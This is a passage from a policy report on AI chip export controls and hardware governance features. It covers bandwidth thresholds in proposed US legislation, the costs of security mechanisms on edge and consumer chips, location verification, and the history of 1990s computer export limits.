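Nvidia describes the April 2025 requirement as covering the H20 and any other chip that matches its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", but gives no figures. Taken literally, this wording would set the memory limit at the H20's 4,000 GB/s. People usually associate the requirement with the much lower limits in the AI Overwatch Act, which are 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for interconnect and 1,700 GB/s for the two combined.

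Nvidia seems to have designed the RTX Pro 6000D to stay just under the memory bandwidth limit, at 1,398 GB/s. The combined limit prevents designers from setting both memory and link bandwidth just under their separate limits. With the H20's 900 GB/s links, the 6000D would have totaled about 2,300 GB/s, well over the combined limit of 1,700 GB/s.

The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, had already used a memory-bandwidth test of 1,400 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware. All three limits appear in both the House's Overwatch bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, and Mast's amendment to the defence bill. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Banks added his version of the Overwatch bill to the Senate's defence bill in July 2026.

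The Overwatch definitions would not change the control-list codes that the Chip Security Act relies on. If Congress passed both bills, a company might need a licence to send a new H20-like chip to China but not have to put a security mechanism on it, unless Commerce judged the chip functionally equivalent to one in 3A090.

### Inference as part of frontier training

Inference chips also matter to people who want to limit training, because developers now use a great deal of inference to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to write many attempts at a problem, software grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked.

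By the usual estimates, writing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. In reinforcement learning, inference is therefore a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains once on every attempt the model writes, and about three-quarters if the developer keeps only one attempt in ten. Inference can take an even larger share of the time because it uses the chip's arithmetic circuits less fully than training does. Engineers at the Chinese company Moonshot and Tsinghua University reported in late 2025 that inference took 63% to 87% of the time in three reinforcement-learning jobs.

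Reinforcement learning has become a large part of training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much computing power going to reinforcement learning as to the earlier stage in which the model learns from existing text. A developer could run the arithmetic-heavy updates to the model on a small number of covered chips and generate the model's attempts at problems on a much larger number of uncovered ones. The two groups would mostly exchange text and updated parameters, so they would not need the fast links that connect chips within a training cluster.

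Developers also use models to generate training data for other models. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with its R1 model. If each example had 5,000 tokens, eight H20s could have generated them all in about eight days at Ant Group's speed. A cutoff for individual chips would not reveal a job that small, wherever it was set, but it might reveal the thousands of chips that a large reinforcement-learning run needs.

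Another reason to cover inference chips is that they can run many copies of a finished model at once. At Ant Group's speed, 10,000 H20s could run about 180,000 copies of a model like R1, each writing 40 tokens per second. Those copies could work as agents, writing software or running experiments. The 10,000 H20s have the same total TPP as about 1,500 H100s, so an official who judged them by TPP would greatly underestimate what they could do.

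Few companies publish how they divide their computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $2 billion went to running models for users and most of the rest to research and training. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that inference made up about half of all AI computing in 2025 and predicted that it would make up about two-thirds in 2026. Inference is too large a share to ignore, but these figures don't measure how much of it helps developers build more capable models.

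### The case for leaving inference chips out

Most inference serves ordinary business, such as answering customers' questions, translating documents and helping programmers. From outside, a chip doing this work looks much the same as one generating training attempts for reinforcement learning. A law that covers inference chips in order to find those used for reinforcement learning will therefore mostly cover chips doing ordinary business.

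The burden on users of inference chips depends on the governance feature. A location check doesn't restrict what a chip can run, so a bank that uses H20s for customer service would lose little beyond some privacy. A feature that slowed a chip or required approval for each large job could interrupt the bank's work. Inference chips are therefore better candidates for location checks than for circuits that control computation.

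Someone who wants only to limit training may also think that TPP already measures the right thing, because the H20's weak arithmetic makes it an expensive way to train a model from scratch. Matching the arithmetic of 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s. At Epoch AI's estimated average price, the H20s would cost about $760 million, compared with around $300 million for the H100s.

Although the H20 is an inference chip, Chinese companies may have used it for training. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Tencent installed H20s in a facility where it trained a large model, very likely in breach of US limits on supercomputers. IFP also counted more than 1.3 million H20s waiting for export to China. Together, those chips have the TPP of about 194,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.55 million H100s.

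The argument for ignoring bandwidth was stronger when developers trained models almost entirely on existing text. Now that reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training, a training limit that ignored inference chips would miss some of the training.

### A bandwidth line on current chips

The next table applies the Overwatch bandwidth tests to several data-centre chips. The speeds are upper limits for one user of a model with 37 billion active parameters.

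| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Tokens per second | In 3A090 | Meets a bandwidth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L2 | 1,544 | 300 | 8 | No | No |
| Nvidia L20 | 1,912 | 864 | 23 | No | No |
| Nvidia L4 | 1,940 | 300 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 108 | No | Yes |
| Google TPU v5e | 3,150 | 819 | 22 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 91 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 216 | Yes | Yes |

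A bandwidth test would newly cover only the H20. The most powerful inference chips also have a high TPP, so 3A090 already includes them. The test would not work as a replacement for TPP, because it misses the L4 and the TPU v5e, a chip Google made largely for inference. If it were added to TPP, it would affect few products other than those companies had designed around the existing limits.

A memory-bandwidth test could still make a large difference to coverage. Epoch AI's shipment estimates, combined with manufacturers' specifications, suggest that the H20 supplied 1.4% of the TPP in data-centre chips shipped from 2022 to September 2025, but about 10% of their memory bandwidth. A TPP cutoff of 4,800 would have covered about 85% of the bandwidth, and adding the 1,400 GB/s test would have raised that to about 95%.

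Designers can respond to a bandwidth cutoff as they have to the others, by making chips that fall just below it. These chips would be less attractive, but a buyer could make up much of the difference by buying more of them. Three chips at 1,398 GB/s have more total bandwidth than one H20. Pooling chips is also easier for inference than for training, because a company can run separate copies of a model on separate groups of chips that hardly communicate.

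The interconnect test could also cover products that have little to do with running models. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, a chip for data-centre network switches, moves 6,400 GB/s. Mast's amendment excludes CPUs but, unlike the Chip Security Act, does not exclude switches. Whether the amendment covers the Tomahawk 5 would depend on whether Commerce considered the chip to have a "digital processing unit". A feature mandate that used these tests should also adopt the Act's exclusion for switches.

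### Chips without DRAM

The memory test counts only DRAM, but some inference chips keep a model's parameters in memory on the die, which is much faster and holds much less. The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia has licensed technology from Groq, which designs such chips, for an accelerator called the Groq 3 LPX. Each Groq 3 chip has zero DRAM bandwidth, but it reads its roughly 500 megabytes of on-chip memory at about 150,000 GB/s, nearly 40 times the H20's rate.

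For now, other tests cover these products. The Groq 3 chip performs about 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 9,600, and its links run at about 2,500 GB/s. Groq's first chip had a TPP of 6,000. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that also stores parameters on the chip itself, and its TPP is over 200,000.

A chip designer could get around those tests. Generating text for one user takes two operations per byte read, so a chip that reads 150,000 GB/s needs only 300 trillion operations per second, a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia could cut the Groq 3's arithmetic speed by slightly more than three-quarters and lose almost none of its single-user speed. On-chip memory also takes up die area, which lowers performance density. If the die were larger than about 750 square millimetres and the links slower than 1,100 GB/s, the chip would not need a licence under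 any test in 3A090 or the Overwatch Act.

Holding all of V3 would take more than 1,300 such chips, and the slower links would delay every token as it passed from chip to chip. An order that large would also be easy to notice. This is therefore a weaker loophole than the H20 was, but a company that wanted very fast replies might still pay for the chips.

Lawmakers could close this gap by counting on-chip bandwidth, but almost every processor has some small, fast on-chip memory, so the rule would need a minimum memory size. A minimum of 200 MB would include Groq's first chip, which has 230 MB, and leave out the RTX 5090, whose main on-chip cache is 96 MB. It would also include AMD's MI300X, which 3A090 already covers. Some server CPUs have more than 1,000 MB, so the exclusion for CPUs would have to stay.

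Even that would miss a chip that does not read a model's parameters from memory. In February 2026 the start-up Taalas introduced one with a small Llama model built permanently into its circuits, and reported about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. But the chip can run only that model, with minor adjustments, so nobody could switch it to a more dangerous one.

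## What governance features cost on low-end, edge and mobile chips

A very low cutoff would cover edge devices such as phones, robots and cameras, which run AI models locally instead of in a data centre. Their chips cost much less than accelerators, so a feature with the same cost per chip takes a larger share of the price. There are also far more of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% (one in 400,000) of all chips produced in 2023.

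### Which edge products come near a line

Nvidia advertises its edge chips, like its gaming cards, by their speed on sparse matrices. It rates the Jetson T5000, a 2025 module that serves as the computer for humanoid robots and other machines, at 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The dense rate is half that:

1,035 × 4 ≈ 4,140

Apple rated the AI unit in the iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, the unit's TPP is 280. Adding the phone's graphics cores, as BIS's method requires, would bring the total to about 350.

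| Product | Advertised speed (trillion operations per second) | Dense speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson T5000 (robots) | 2,070 (4-bit, sparse) | 1,035 | 4,140 |
| Nvidia Jetson T4000 (robots) | 1,200 (4-bit, sparse) | 600 | 2,400 |
| Copilot+ laptop, minimum | 40 (8-bit) | 40 | 320 |
| iPhone 15 Pro, AI unit only | 35 | 35 | 280 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super (drones, small robots) | 67 (8-bit, sparse) | 33.5 | 270 |
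| Google Coral Edge TPU (cameras, sensors) | 4 (8-bit) | 4 | 32 |

The phone would need to be more than four times as fast to reach 1,600, the lowest TPP value in 3A090. The T5000 is already well past that, at 86% of 4,800. Its performance density would be about 4.9 even on the largest possible single die, so a data-centre version would fall under 3A090. The T5000 is exempt because Nvidia sells it for robots and its TPP is below 4,800. Two on one circuit board would count as about 8,300, which is too high for the exemption.

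Robotics modules are also a cheap source of computing power. About 38,000 T5000s would match the peak performance of 10,000 H100s. At Nvidia's launch price of $2,999 for large orders, they would cost $115 million, less than half the price of the H100s, and draw about 5 megawatts. They would train a large model slowly, because each has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s, about a twelfth of the H100's. Still, if a law exempted edge products, regulators would need to watch for bulk orders of these modules, as they would for gaming cards.

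### The parts of the cost

A feature that a chip's owner can't easily fake needs a root of trust, a small protected circuit that holds the chip's secret keys and checks its firmware. Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia back Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design for data-centre chips. An engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis, for its article *Caliptra*, that the circuit would take up well under one square millimetre on a 7-nanometre process. CHIPS Alliance's *Integration spec*, the manual for companies adding Caliptra to a chip, now lists its area as 0.49 square millimetres on an advanced process, excluding read-only memory.

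OpenTitan, an open design modelled on the security chip in Google's Pixel phones, is bigger. In *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024), Ciani, Parisi and colleagues built a version into a small 22-nanometre chip, where it took up 1.7 of the 7.28 square millimetres.

By common estimates of wafer prices, the silicon for the two designs costs a similar amount, about 13 cents for Caliptra and 10 cents for OpenTitan, because OpenTitan's older process is much cheaper. But Caliptra would take up 0.06% of an H100's die, while OpenTitan took up 23% of the chip that Ciani and colleagues made. They concluded that OpenTitan would not fit in low-area designs unless it was trimmed further, for instance by cutting the flash memory, whose controller alone filled about 35% of OpenTitan's area.

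Caliptra would be awkward to include in the smallest chips too. CHIPS Alliance's *Hardware spec* gives it 512 kibibytes of working memory. The ESP32-S3, a microcontroller that sells for about $3 and can run very small AI models, has the same amount in total.

Features that measure or limit computation need more circuitry. Ansari describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 security blocks, each with up to 40,000 transistors, across a chip so that its owner would have to disable them all. The blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. On an edge chip with a billion transistors, they would use up to 40%. A designer could use fewer blocks, but the owner would then have fewer to disable.

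The factory also has to give each chip its own identity. According to CHIPS Alliance, a manufacturer using Caliptra must burn secret values into one-time fuses and issue each chip a certificate. The manufacturer should also make sure that no two chips get the same secret and that nobody signs certificates for chips that don't exist.

Prices of stand-alone security chips give a rough idea of what this costs. Future Electronics' *ATECC608C-SSHCZ-B* lists a small one at 61 cents in quantities of 1,100 or more. Microchip's *ATECC608B-TNGACT* lists a close relative with keys already loaded at $1.26, so loading the keys seems to add about 65 cents. Mouser's *Security ICs / Authentication ICs ECC/ECDH, I2C, SOIC Bulk* lists a trusted platform module (TPM), the type of security chip found in most PCs, at $3.78 each when bought by the thousand.

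Soldering a separate security chip beside an AI chip would be cheaper than redesigning the AI chip, but much weaker, because a location check would only prove where the security chip was. A smuggler could remove the security chip, leave it behind and ship the rest of the board.

Tamper-resistant packaging is harder to price. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure around both the accelerator and a secure processor that could make the chip destroy itself if someone broke in. Nobody sells one for AI chips. Card readers that erase their keys when opened sell for well under $100, which suggests a basic version for a small device might add around $10. An enclosure for a chip that gives off hundreds of watts of heat would cost more.

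Design and certification are one-off costs, so the cost per chip depends on how many chips the company sells. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warned that secure enclaves on specialised AI hardware would need new investment for every design, which is expensive when product generations are short and batches small. If the work costs $2 million, it adds $2 per chip for a product that sells a million units and $200 per chip for one that sells 10,000.

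Estimates of the cost of running the checks vary a lot. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, but the other IAPS estimate, which involves 100 to 500 servers, implies a much higher cost. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* mentions only "a dozen or more" servers. At $25,000 per server per year, a dozen would cost about $300,000 a year.

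The government would need more staff as well. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at an average of $240,000 each a year. They would write the regulations, process licence applications and look for unlicensed exporters, even though the bill covers only advanced chips sent abroad.

The table adds up the costs to the company for a product that sells a million units. The figures for certification and packaging are assumptions, and packaging makes up more than half of the total.

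| Part | Cost per chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Root-of-trust circuit | $0.15 | Caliptra's area, plus an allowance for read-only memory |
| Loading keys | $0.65 | Price gap between blank and pre-loaded security chips |
| Design and certification | $2.00 | Assumed $2 million |
| Tamper-resistant packaging | $10.00 | Assumed |
| Location checks, first year | $4.00 | Firmware and 100 servers, rounded up |
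| **Total** | **$16.80** | |

### Cost as a share of the price

The next table compares both the full $16.80 and the $1.26 price of a security chip with keys to the prices of five products. The H100's price comes from rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which values 1,700 of them at $42.5 million. The other four are approximate retail or launch prices.

| Product | TPP | Price | Security chip ($1.26) | All parts ($16.80) |
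|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | $25,000 | 0.005% | 0.07% |
| Nvidia Jetson T5000 | 4,140 | $2,999 | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| Intel Arc B580 (gaming card) | 1,860 | $249 | 0.5% | 7% |
| Google Coral module | 32 | $20 | 6% | 84% |
| ESP32-S3 microcontroller | under 1 | $3 | 42% | 560% |

If a company can ignore a cost of up to 1% of a product's price, the full set of parts is negligible only on products above about $1,700, and the security chip only on those above about $130. The robotics module could carry the full set. The gaming card could carry the security chip, but the full set costs $16.80, which might well exceed Intel's profit on the card. For the two cheapest products, even the security chip is a serious expense.

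The Arc B580 matters most for choosing a cutoff because it costs only $249 but has a TPP above 1,600. If a law with a cutoff of 1,600 covered gaming cards, tamper-resistant packaging would make budget cards noticeably more expensive. Without the packaging, the governance features would cost $6.80, or just under 3% of the card's price. Their cost is a very large percentage of the price only for chips with a TPP in the tens or less, and no cutoff in US rules or the bills before Congress would require features on those chips.

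### Secure hardware that is already there

Many cheap devices already have secure hardware, though the discussion above assumes a chip that starts with none. Ciani and colleagues list several widely used examples: Titan M in Pixel phones, Microsoft's Pluton in Windows PCs, TPMs in PCs and servers, and TrustZone, a protected mode in Arm processors for phones and embedded devices. iPhones have their own secure processor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that secure enclaves are common on commodity chips but less common on state-of-the-art AI chips.

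A $500 phone may have better security hardware than a $25,000 accelerator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that Nvidia's leading chips have a general-purpose system processor but no dedicated hardware security module, and warns that trustworthy on-chip verification could mean replacing millions of chips. Phones and recent PCs already have security hardware, so most of the added cost would come from writing the software and running the scheme.

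Apple or Google would still have to agree to use a phone's secure processor for location checks, or a law would have to make them. That processor protects the owner's fingerprints and payment cards, and many owners would feel betrayed if it also checked their location for a government. Losing some of those customers could cost the company far more than 65 cents a phone.

Some governance features need only firmware, while others need new silicon. To sign a reply to a location check, a device needs a protected key and some code. Phones, many PCs and Nvidia's Jetson modules already have somewhere to keep such a key, so the manufacturer could add this feature through an update, even to devices it has already sold. A microcontroller without protected storage would need new hardware.

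Metering and licensing computation would require new hardware in almost all chips. Ansari says on-chip metering still requires research. He cites an estimate that development would take leading chip companies 18 months to 4 years, with about 4 more years before enough of the new chips were in use. Makers of cheap edge chips would probably take longer, since they have smaller engineering teams and often sell the same design for a decade.

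Chips may be identifiable without stored keys. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel recognise a GPU by small physical quirks in its hardware, a method that would suit gaming cards shipped without a key. It re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A system that checked 100 million gaming cards and misidentified one in a million would make 100 errors in each round of checks.

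### Devices that move or go offline

Checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a server works well in a data centre because the chip doesn't move and has a fast wired connection. A phone on a 4G network often takes about 40 milliseconds to answer, mostly because of the radio link. A reply that slow proves only that the phone is within 6,000 kilometres of the server, so a phone in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, could pass a check meant to confirm that it was in Singapore.

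Most phones already have GPS, but it isn't secure enough to verify a chip's location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes GPS as "not sufficiently secure against spoofing attacks", and the CSET researchers told Tavenner that its security fell short. GPS is good enough for finding a lost phone because the owner has no reason to fake the location, as a chip smuggler would.

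Phones also cross borders routinely. A data-centre chip that turns up in another country is a useful lead for an investigator, but people made about 1.4 billion international trips in 2024, most of them with a phone. A system that flagged every phone outside the country where its owner bought it would raise so many false alarms that investigators would struggle to find the few real cases.

Robots and industrial cameras move less but may be offline for months on a farm, in a mine or on a ship. If a feature only reports location, a missed report from such a device is little evidence that it was smuggled. If the feature stops the chip when a check is overdue, a broken antenna could shut down a harvesting robot. A long grace period would avoid that, but it would also give a smuggler more time before the chip stopped.

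CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits for data centres with no outside connection. Audits work there because one visit covers many chips. If a visit costs $1,000, checking 10,000 accelerators in one building costs 10 cents per chip, while checking a single robot on a farm costs a third of the price of its T5000.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which nearby systems regularly confirm each other's presence. An investigator would learn only that the machines were still together, not where they were. A warehouse could use this for a fleet of robots without sending anything over the internet, but it would not work for a device that operates alone.

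On the smallest devices, each check also uses battery life. If a sensor uses 10 joules to connect to a mobile network and answer, daily checks would drain two AA batteries, which hold roughly 30,000 joules, in about eight years even if the sensor did nothing else. Weekly checks would be practical, but a sensor that runs on AA batteries is no use for training a large model.

### When the chip belongs to a person

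Officials who track a data-centre chip learn which building a company uses, but tracking the chip in a phone or gaming laptop would show them where its owner goes. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hardware-enabled mechanisms, if implemented carelessly, could let governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

Transformer notes that timed replies do not reveal a chip's exact location, so they would not identify someone's home. But over months, a laptop's replies would show when its owner left town or went abroad. A less precise check would protect the owner's privacy but be less useful for catching smugglers. In the European Union, location data about an identifiable person is personal data, so a company collecting it would need a legal basis and would have to protect the data.

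Ownership records would be similarly difficult to maintain for gaming cards. A cloud company can report that it has sold 500 accelerators, but someone who sells a used graphics card online is unlikely to file a report. After a few years, the registry would list many people who no longer owned the cards registered to them.

Companies have their own reason to know how customers use gaming cards. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some customers have connected large numbers of them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. A narrower check could detect this without tracking individuals. For example, the card's software could send a report only when the card was working with dozens of others, so a home PC would send nothing. Someone running a warehouse of connected cards would try to disable the check, but households would have much less reason to object.

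### Small firms

A small company can buy the parts. Microchip's *Product Identification System* lists security chips with preloaded keys in reels of 100, so a start-up doesn't need its own secure key-loading facility. Staffing is harder. If a robot maker spends $75,000 a year on someone to keep records and answer Commerce's questions, and sells 2,000 robots, that adds $37.50 to each robot, more than twice the cost of all the parts in the table.

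CBO expects the Chip Security Act to cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive. That estimate counts only what companies that do not need an export licence would spend on supplying information to the Commerce Department. It excludes what licensed exporters would spend on the security mechanisms themselves, because conditions attached to an export licence do not legally count as mandates. It also covers only advanced chips, most of which come from a few very large companies, so it cannot be applied to the hundreds of companies that make cameras and drones.

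The cost depends heavily on who has to comply. If the duty falls on the company that designs the chip, as in the June 2026 amendment, a robot maker that buys T5000s can leave the firmware, keys and servers to Nvidia. A start-up that designs its own edge chips has to handle these itself and spread the same certification cost over far fewer sales. Lawmakers could exempt designers whose yearly shipments fall below some total TPP. With a limit of one million, equal to about 63 H100s, a start-up could ship 31,000 chips like the Coral Edge TPU a year and stay exempt, but only 241 like the T5000.

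## Fixed cutoffs and cutoffs that move with the hardware

A fixed cutoff that excludes phones and cheap gaming cards today will eventually cover them, because chips keep getting faster. BIS chose the TPP cutoff of 4,800 in October 2022, when it was 96% of the A100's TPP and 30% of the new H100's. The same cutoff is 8% of the B300's TPP and about 3% of Rubin's.

### When ordinary chips would reach 4,800

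The time a type of chip needs to reach a cutoff depends on how far below it the chip starts and how quickly its performance doubles:

years = doubling time × log₂(cutoff ÷ current TPP)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. Estimates of the doubling time differ. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that dense 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, which is growth of 62% a year. They compare this with an Epoch AI estimate of 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.25 years. Epoch AI covered about 170 devices from several companies, including many that few AI developers use.

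Nvidia's RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card from March 2025, has a TPP of about 1,980. At the faster rate, its successors would reach 4,800 in

1.43 × log₂(4,800 ÷ 1,980) ≈ 1.8 years

The table gives the resulting dates for this card and for the AI processor in a Copilot+ laptop. The last column uses the growth of Nvidia's mid-range gaming cards.

| Product | Starting TPP | Doublings needed | Doubling every 1.43 years | Every 2.25 years | Every 6.1 years |
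|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 (2025) | 1,980 | 1.3 | 2027 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Copilot+ minimum (2024) | 320 | 3.9 | 2030 | 2033 | 2048 |

For gaming cards, the last column is the most believable. The RTX 2070, the RTX 5070's counterpart in 2018, had a TPP of about 955, so mid-range cards took more than six years to double. Nvidia used much of its improvement to make dies smaller and cheaper instead. But performance can jump in a single generation. The top gaming card went from a TPP of about 2,300 in 2020 to 5,280 in 2022, and a similar jump would take the RTX 5070's successor to about 4,600.

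The performance of laptop chips is harder to predict. Between 2024 and 2026, the AI unit in Qualcomm's leading laptop chip rose from 45 to 80 trillion operations per second, close to Epoch AI's rate, while Intel's rose only from 48 to 50.

Reaching 4,800 matters more for gaming cards than for data-centre chips, because 3A090 exempts products not sold for data centres only below that score. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of hardware export controls, cites the RTX 4090 as a consumer card that already exceeds it and predicts that officials will respond to loopholes by restricting more types of hardware. If a feature mandate copied the 3A090 values and nobody updated them, it would probably start to cover $550 gaming cards in the early 2030s.

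### CPUs that crossed the line

Some general-purpose processors have already crossed the cutoff. CSET checked more than 900 AI chip products against the 3A090 values and found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence for China. Another 13, all Intel Xeon server CPUs, appeared to qualify for the NAC notice procedure. CSET thinks BIS probably did not mean to control CPUs, since BIS left them off its list of target chips.

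CPUs reached the performance cutoff because their designers added circuits for multiplying matrices. Running a model on the CPU makes programming easier and avoids moving data to a separate accelerator. Cloud companies also had trouble getting GPUs. The South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Intel's Xeon CPUs for some AI applications.

Manufacturers rarely publish the figure needed to calculate a CPU's TPP, so CSET multiplied the operations each core can do per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. The result depends on which clock speed an exporter uses. Intel's Xeon 8592+ has 64 cores, each of which can do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. Its TPP is about 3,040 with all cores boosted to 2.9 gigahertz and about 1,990 at its base speed of 1.9 gigahertz. Because the chip has roughly 1,526 square millimetres of silicon, it falls under paragraph b of 3A090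 at the boosted speed but is uncontrolled at the base speed. When CSET wrote, BIS had not said which speed to use.

CSET expected more CPUs to exceed the cutoff each year and designers to respond by disabling the matrix circuits in versions for China. Both the Chip Security Act and Mast's amendment avoid this problem by excluding CPUs by name. That exempts ordinary servers however fast they become, but it gives designers a reason to call a chip a CPU. To prevent this, the bills limit the exclusion to processors that are not GPUs "or similar products", which leaves Commerce to decide how much matrix arithmetic a CPU can do before it is similar to a GPU.

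### Computer export limits in the 1990s

The United States has already tried to keep a performance cutoff up to date. In the 1990s it required licences to export computers above certain performance limits, which it set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, MTOPS measured theoretical peak performance. Presidents changed the limits seven times between 1993 and 2002.

From 1996, the rules divided countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan were in tier 1 and needed no licences, while Iran, Iraq and Libya were in tier 4 and could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which had roughly 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

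| Revision | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 (before the tiers) | 1,500, up from 195 | 1,500, up from 195 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

(The tier 2 limit rose from 10,000 in 1996 to 45,000 in August 2000. In January 2001 President Clinton merged tiers 1 and 2 and removed it.)

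Much of the 1996 revision came from a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, *Building on the Basics* (1995). They argued that a control on computers makes sense only if some important military work needs such machines, countries of concern can use them for that work, and the machines can be controlled in practice. Small, cheap computers that sell in large numbers fail the last condition, so a sensible cutoff must be above their performance but no higher than the military work requires. According to GAO (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, the study found that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become less and less effective.

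Congress then made the limits harder to change. In 1997, Diamond reported in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* that American computers had gone to Russia and China, possibly for nuclear weapons work. The defence act for fiscal 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and gave other agencies ten days to object. The President could raise that level only by sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days.

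Hardware quickly overtook the notification level. By August 2000, one mass-market microprocessor could do 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, more than Congress had chosen for a whole computer less than three years earlier. The long wait also led to a level of 28,000 MTOPS that exporters used for less than three weeks in 2001. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) records that this level took effect on February 28. By then Congress had shortened the wait to 60 days and Clinton had reported another increase in January, so the next level took effect on March 20, according to the Commerce Department's notice *High Performance Computer Export*.

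### What the auditors found

GAO reviewed several of these increases and found them poorly justified. The July 1999 report to Congress defended the new limits by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but GAO could not assess that claim because no law or regulation defined either term.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) went further and called the whole system ineffective. People had already linked ordinary machines into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single computer. The August 2000 report to Congress mentioned 22 military uses for computers up to the new limit, while a government-sponsored study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer had listed 172. MTOPS had also become a poor measure because it depended mostly on clock speed and largely ignored memory and connections between processors. Experts found that real performance could differ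 from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

The January 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS followed a request from a computer industry group. The White House told Congress that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would come close to the new limit. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys made such a server. Demand was also low, since exporters had applied for just 16 licences at or above 85,000 MTOPS in 2001. The Pentagon could do 98% of its military computing on machines at or below the new limit.

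The State Department replied that clusters had made the controls ineffective anyway. GAO answered that some countries had struggled to build and run clusters, and that a higher limit would let them buy a finished machine instead. Both points also apply to pooling AI chips.

Replacing the measure took even longer than raising the number. Commerce wrote in 2002 that it needed a change in the law to drop MTOPS, but in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 provisions. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, had recently adopted a measure in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The United States switched in April 2006. By then ordinary desktop computers exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers, since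 most new ones in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

The new measure also became outdated, because it counted only 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022, then fell as the company used the space for AI circuits. AMD's best chip of 2025 did 63 times as much 64-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's. A cutoff in 64-bit operations would rank the B300 below the H100, and updating the number would not change that. TPP could fail in a similar way if AI work moved to operations it measures poorly.

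### Four ways to set the line

A law on governance features could leave its cutoff fixed, let an agency revise it, tie it to a formula, or apply different values to chips released at different times.

| Rule | Example | Who moves the line | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by statute | The values in Mast's amendment | Congress | It reaches ordinary chips |
| Revised by an agency | 3A090 | BIS | It moves late, or too far |
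| Indexed by formula | 30% of the best chip on sale | Nobody | It releases powerful older chips |
| Keyed to release date | A stricter test for chips first sold after a set day | Nobody | Companies keep selling old designs |

A fixed cutoff is the easiest to plan around, and no company can lobby an agency to change it. But it becomes outdated as computers get faster, as export limits on the length of encryption keys did.

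Mast's amendment is close to a fixed rule. BIS could not change the amendment's values until 24 months after Commerce gives Congress a national AI strategy, which the amendment requires but sets no deadline for. Any change would also need 30 days' consultation with Congress, an updated strategy and a majority vote of an interagency committee. If the strategy took six months, BIS would have to wait two and a half years. By then, a typical new data-centre chip would have 2.2 times today's TPP at Epoch AI's growth rate and 3.4 times at Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate.

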